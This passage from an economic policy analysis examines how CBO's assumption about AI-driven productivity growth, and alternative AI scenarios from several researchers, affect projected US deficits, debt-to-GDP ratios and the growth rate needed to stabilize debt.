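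*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the Karger survey, cites a 0.6-point increase in TFP growth during the internet boom of the late 1990s. An increase of that size from AI would be consistent with CBO's 0.1 point only if about half a point of it replaced other sources of growth. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption, and nobody can check it because the economy without AI can't be observed.

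### Extreme outcomes and a single projection

If CBO's projection is a median, its small number can be consistent with taking extreme outcomes seriously, contrary to another criticism of the agency. This is true even when growth is uncertain for many other reasons. If a hundred equally likely futures are ranked by average growth, and AI adds 3 points a year in ten of them spread evenly through the ranking, the mean rises by 0.3 point.

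The median barely moves, because about five of the ten futures were already in the top half. Only the other five cross the middle, which shifts the median up by about five places in the original ranking. If two-thirds of the ordinary futures lie within half a point of the center, the median rises by about 0.07 point. A forecaster could accept the 10 percent chance and still publish a median close to CBO's.

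The economists in the survey gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expected growth in that case to be 0.8 percentage points above their overall forecast. If their medians are close to averages, the chance of rapid progress adds a little over 0.1 percentage points to expected growth in the late 2020s. This rough estimate is about as large as CBO's whole AI assumption but much smaller than the effect in the invented example.

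Using the mean would make the official deficit projections depend heavily on a guess. A 1 percent chance of 30 percent growth adds nearly 0.3 point to the mean, and a 3 percent chance adds more than 0.8 point, but nobody can reliably tell those chances apart for an event without precedent. The mean would also describe an unlikely future. In the invented example, the mean includes 0.3 point from AI, although AI adds either 3 points or nothing.

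Congress needs a single baseline to measure the cost of bills, and a median is a reasonable choice for that purpose. CBO can publish scenarios beside it to show what the median leaves out, as it already does for faster and slower productivity growth in its long-term projections. But a scenario that changes only productivity would miss much of what makes AI unusual. An AI scenario would also need to include job losses and a shift of income from workers to owners of capital, as Elmendorf and his coauthors did in theirs.

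Elmendorf told The Center Square that the uncertainty matters more than the growth rate, and he sees it as a reason to adopt insurance-like policies before the scale of disruption is clear. If CBO published AI scenarios to inform such policies, it would have to decide whether to assign them probabilities. The probabilities would be hard to defend, but without them members of Congress could treat a remote scenario as likely, or pick whichever one suited their budget.

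## How much a different assumption would change deficits and debt

CBO regularly estimates how small errors in its economic forecast would affect the budget. For productivity, it tests an error of a tenth of a percentage point a year, the same size as the AI assumption. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (April 2026) presents estimates for four such errors. Each alone would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to the $24.4 trillion in deficits projected for 2027 through 2036.

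In the 2024 edition, CBO estimated that productivity growth a tenth of a percentage point slower would add $304 billion to deficits over ten years, near the top of a range from $142 billion to $324 billion. If productivity sits at a similar point in the 2026 range, the same slowdown would now add about $350 billion, or 1.4 percent of projected deficits. Lower spending offsets only part of the lost revenue. The effect grows over time, reaching $71 billion a year by 2034 in the 2024 edition. CBO describes these effects as roughly symmetrical, so $350 billion is also a fair guess at how much the AI assumption lowers projected deficits.

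A different AI assumption would change the ratio of debt to GDP by more than the change in borrowing alone, because GDP would change too. According to CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), debt reaches $56 trillion in 2036, or 120 percent of GDP. Without the AI assumption, GDP that year would be about 1 percent smaller, which would raise the ratio by 1.2 percentage points. The extra borrowing would add another 0.8 point, bringing debt to about 122 percent of GDP.

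Congress could lower projected debt far more by changing spending. CBO told Senator Grassley that debt in 2036 would be about 106 percent of GDP if spending other than interest returned to 18.3 percent of GDP, its average over the fifty years before the pandemic. Productivity growth would have to exceed the baseline by roughly 0.7 percentage point a year to have the same effect.

Readers who assume a different effect from AI can scale these figures. For example, an extra half a percentage point of growth would reduce ten-year deficits by around $1.8 trillion, or 7 percent. CBO also offers a workbook where users can enter their own values for productivity, the labor force, interest rates and inflation. The workbook uses the January 2025 projections, and its results only approximate those of CBO's full models.

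Higher interest rates could cancel much of the gain in the first decade. In the 2024 edition, raising all interest rates by 0.1 percentage point adds $324 billion to ten-year deficits, slightly more than 0.1 point of faster productivity growth saves. CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by a similar amount. Unless the productivity estimate already includes that effect, ten-year deficits would be almost unchanged. But by 2034, faster productivity growth reduces the annual deficit by $71 billion while higher rates add $50 billion, so most of the benefit comes later.

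### CBO's thirty-year test

In May 2025, CBO published eight alternatives to its long-term projections, six with different economic conditions and two with different budget policies. In the baseline, debt rises from 100 percent of GDP in 2025 to 156 percent in 2055. If productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than CBO expected, debt would reach only 113 percent.

Some investors and journalists treated this as an AI forecast. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* says the faster growth happens "because of artificial intelligence" and refers to CBO's "upbeat AI scenario". But it also says that CBO does not attribute the scenario to AI alone.

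The test is routine and appeared in earlier editions. In 2023, CBO estimated that debt in 2053 would be 137 percent of GDP if productivity grew half a point faster and 228 percent if it grew half a point slower, compared with 181 percent in the baseline. In the 2024 edition, according to the American Action Forum, the slower path put debt at 211 percent of GDP in 2054, with output about 14 percent lower and interest rates half a point lower. Betz reused the May 2025 test in his presentation that July without mentioning AI. CBO was measuring how sensitive its projections are to productivity growth from any source, and it gave no view on how likely AI was to add half a point.

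### Where the long-run saving comes from

Dynan and colleagues built AI scenarios by applying the percentage changes from the May 2025 tests to CBO's newest extended baseline, in which debt reaches 175 percent of GDP in 2056. Their AI gains are in addition to the small one CBO already assumes. In the simplest scenario, TFP in the nonfarm business sector grows by 1.6 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16 percent larger than in the baseline, and debt is 136 percent of GDP, 39 percentage points lower.

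Higher tax revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points of this saving, because receipts grow just slightly faster than GDP. They grow faster because income tax brackets rise no faster than prices, so real income growth pushes people into higher brackets. CBO estimates that this effect raises revenue by 0.14 percent of GDP after three decades.

Another 7 points come from debt the government already owes. Debt equal to 101 percent of GDP, the level in 2026, equals only 87 percent when GDP is 16 percent larger, a drop of 14 points. But interest rates also rise, and the Treasury pays the higher rates as it replaces old bonds, which offsets roughly half of the drop.

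The remaining 30 points come from noninterest spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Part of this slower growth results from current law, which ties Social Security benefits to wages only until a person retires and to prices after that. Higher incomes also reduce the number of people who qualify for Medicaid.

The rest comes from how CBO sets up its tests. In a faster-growth scenario, CBO holds Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, then lets spending per beneficiary rise with GDP per person. It also assumes faster growth has no effect on discretionary spending, which includes defense, transportation and research. If that were true, discretionary spending would keep shrinking relative to the economy.

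Dynan and colleagues reject that last assumption as a description of current policy and instead use the rule from CBO's extended baseline. Under that rule, discretionary spending rises with inflation for ten years and then, after a five-year transition, with GDP. With faster growth, such spending still shrinks relative to the economy: it equals 4.5 percent of GDP after thirty years, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025. Under the CBO assumption they reject, it would fall to 4.0 percent, and the estimated saving would be larger.

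Even with this change, they warn that the gain "may prove at least partly illusory". To realize the full gain, Congress would have to let retirees fall behind workers, many public services fall behind private spending, and taxes take a larger share of income. Past Congresses have mostly not allowed this. Relative to GDP, revenue and nondefense discretionary spending have shown no trend over six decades, and defense spending has shown none over three. If Congress kept all noninterest spending at its baseline share of GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

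That is an extreme case, because the Social Security formula holds down spending unless Congress changes it. But the objection is strong for discretionary programs, which Congress must fund every year. A richer country would also have to pay higher wages to its soldiers, scientists and park rangers.

### Inequality, lost jobs and the taxation of capital

The other three scenarios change who gains from AI and who loses work.

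| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Reduction in workers | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 point | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39% of GDP |
| 2. Higher inequality | 0.5 point | None | Top fifth of households | 49% of GDP |
| 3. Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 point | 2% | Top fifth of households | 49% of GDP |
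| 4. Gains to capital, lasting job loss | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 49% of GDP |

Greater inequality improves the budget in these estimates. The top fifth of households paid an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes in 2022, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, so the Treasury collects more of the new income if it all goes to the top fifth. Medicaid spending falls by less than in the first scenario, because poorer families don't share in the growth, but the extra tax revenue exceeds the lost Medicaid savings.

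The third scenario gives the same result as the second largely because of its assumptions. About 3 million people are out of work at any given time because of AI, but other workers make up for the lost labor, so GDP does not fall. Dynan and colleagues also leave out the added cost of benefits for displaced workers. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP.

In the fourth scenario growth speeds up by twice as much, but debt falls no further, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of about 10 percent on new investments that earn just enough to cover their funding costs. For profits above that level and for returns on existing assets, they combine corporate and capital gains taxes to get 28 percent. Weighting the two rates equally gives 19 percent, which they lower to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. If the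 income went to both workers and capital owners in the top fifth, and the government taxed it at 25.9 percent, debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49, to about 81 percent of GDP in 2056, which is lower than it is today.

The 15 percent rate depends on several rough assumptions, including the even mix. Still, with a gap of 45 points, the form AI income takes could affect the debt as much as a large difference in growth would. A forecaster who doubled the AI assumption without considering who would receive the income could badly overstate the saving.

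### Costs that an ordinary boom would not bring

AI could also raise spending directly. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) model a "once-in-a-generation" rise in productivity and then add effects specific to AI. Without those effects, the rise in productivity would cut the annual deficit by about 5 percentage points by 2036, from roughly 6 or 7 percent of GDP to 2 percent.

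They then test a version that disrupts the labor market, one that improves health, and one that combines everything. Five effects shrink the saving:

- People live longer and collect Social Security and Medicare for more years.
- Displaced workers leave the labor force, and more people need income support.
- Income shifts from wages to capital, which the government taxes at lower rates.
- Higher interest rates make the debt more expensive.
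- An arms race in military AI pushes up defense spending.

Together these offsets could erase more than half of the gain, which would still leave the deficit above 4 percent of GDP in 2036. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate matters more than any other variable, so the offsets reduce the benefit of a boom without reversing it.

In an article for Fortune, Bove (2026) gives the saving before offsets as $2.2 trillion by 2036. This is almost certainly the reduction in that single year's deficit, since 5 percent of a $46 trillion economy is $2.3 trillion. The CSIS analysis also has a figure of $2.2 trillion, but that is the extra borrowing if recent productivity gains fade. By CBO's rule of thumb, one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year reduces the deficit by around $700 billion after a decade. A saving of $2.2 trillion would therefore take about 3 extra points, or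 thirty times the AI assumption in CBO's baseline, although a rule for small changes may not hold for one this large.

In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, Riedl (2026) considers a more modest boom, with one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, about the size of the technology boom from 1995 to 2005. That would raise revenue by $834 billion in 2036, close to what CBO's rule implies. Riedl raises the total to about $1 trillion to allow for other gains, such as better tax enforcement. Support for displaced workers would cost $250 billion, and interest rates 0.4 percentage point higher would cost $240 billion. After some interest savings from lower borrowing, the net gain would be about $600 billion.

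Riedl compares this with a projected 2036 deficit of $4.4 trillion, rather than CBO's $3.1 trillion, because she assumes that current policies continue even where current law would end them. The displacement cost is the least certain item. She estimates it at 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue, and a universal benefit of $3,000 a year would use up all of that revenue.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, is somewhat more optimistic about the debt. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), debt levels off relative to GDP in the lab's best scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment. If many people lose their jobs and the government supports them, the outlook still improves, but by less. The think tank Third Way reports that the lab estimates the annual deficit would improve by 0.8 percent of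 GDP by 2035, after the cost of helping workers adjust.

### How much growth would stabilize the debt

Some public figures expect growth to solve the problem. Riedl quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "the budget may balance without us doing anything". Balancing the budget is harder than stabilizing debt relative to GDP, because debt can keep growing without rising relative to GDP if the economy grows at least as fast. Riedl estimates that a balanced budget would require labor productivity growth of about 5.5 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent.

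Estimates of the growth needed to stabilize the debt also vary widely. Ma reports that Swagel told the Minneapolis Fed conference in October that real GDP would have to grow by 5 to 6 percent a year, but warned that he was doing the arithmetic on the spot. A month earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts the required average at 3.5 to 4 percent over a decade.

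These numbers differ mainly because of interest rates and the primary deficit, which is the deficit without interest costs. With debt and deficits measured as shares of GDP, the usual approximation is

yearly change in debt = primary deficit + (interest rate − growth of nominal GDP) × debt

Debt is now about 100 percent of GDP. To hold it there, nominal growth has to equal the interest rate plus the primary deficit. Subtracting inflation of about 2 percent gives the required real growth rate.

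CBO projects primary deficits of $8.3 trillion over the next ten years, or about 2.1 percent of GDP. Interest makes up the other $16.1 trillion of the total deficit, which implies an average rate of about 3.7 percent on debt that rises from $31 trillion to $56 trillion. The required nominal growth is then 3.7 + 2.1, or 5.8 percent, which is 3.8 percent in real terms. That falls within the Penn Wharton range, though Penn Wharton's economists may have calculated their range differently.

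Swagel assumed interest rates of 4 to 5 percent and concluded that nominal growth would have to be 7 to 8 percent. His numbers imply a primary deficit of about 3 percent of GDP, larger than CBO's ten-year average. The higher interest rates and the larger deficit both raise the required growth. Higher rates are a reasonable assumption in a boom, and long-term yields were already at a 24-year high when he spoke. But with CBO's average primary deficit and the middle of his interest range, the required real growth would be about 4.6 percent, so his estimate looks a little high.

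The 3 percent real growth that Bessent projects could stabilize the debt ratio under favorable conditions. At an interest rate of 3.7 percent and nominal growth of 5 percent, the ratio stays level if the primary deficit is 1.3 percent of GDP. Real growth of 3 percent instead of CBO's 1.8 percent could bring the primary deficit down to that level within the decade, provided Congress did not spend the new revenue. But if interest rates rose as much as growth did, they would be nearly 5 percent, about the same as nominal growth, and the debt ratio would keep rising until the primary deficit disappeared.

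Debt also pushes up interest rates. Swagel said that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises long-term rates by 0.015 percentage points. The projected rise in debt from 100 to 120 percent of GDP would add 0.3 percentage points. Higher rates widen the deficit, which adds to the debt and raises rates again.

CBO's director, Swagel, estimated that growth of 5 to 6 percent would be needed to offset a large primary deficit right away. In CBO's thirty-year test, half a point of extra productivity growth was enough to hold debt to 113 percent of GDP in 2055. The growth needed is lower in the test partly because the outlook has worsened since May 2025, and also because debt in the test can rise for a while as spending grows more slowly than GDP and the primary deficit shrinks.

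Congress could also close the gap by cutting spending or raising taxes. Brookings estimates that permanent changes totaling 2.33 percent of GDP, beginning in 2027, would keep debt in 2056 at its current level of 99 percent of GDP. That would be about $707 billion a year in today's economy. If Congress waited for faster growth and it did not come, the adjustment would have to be larger.
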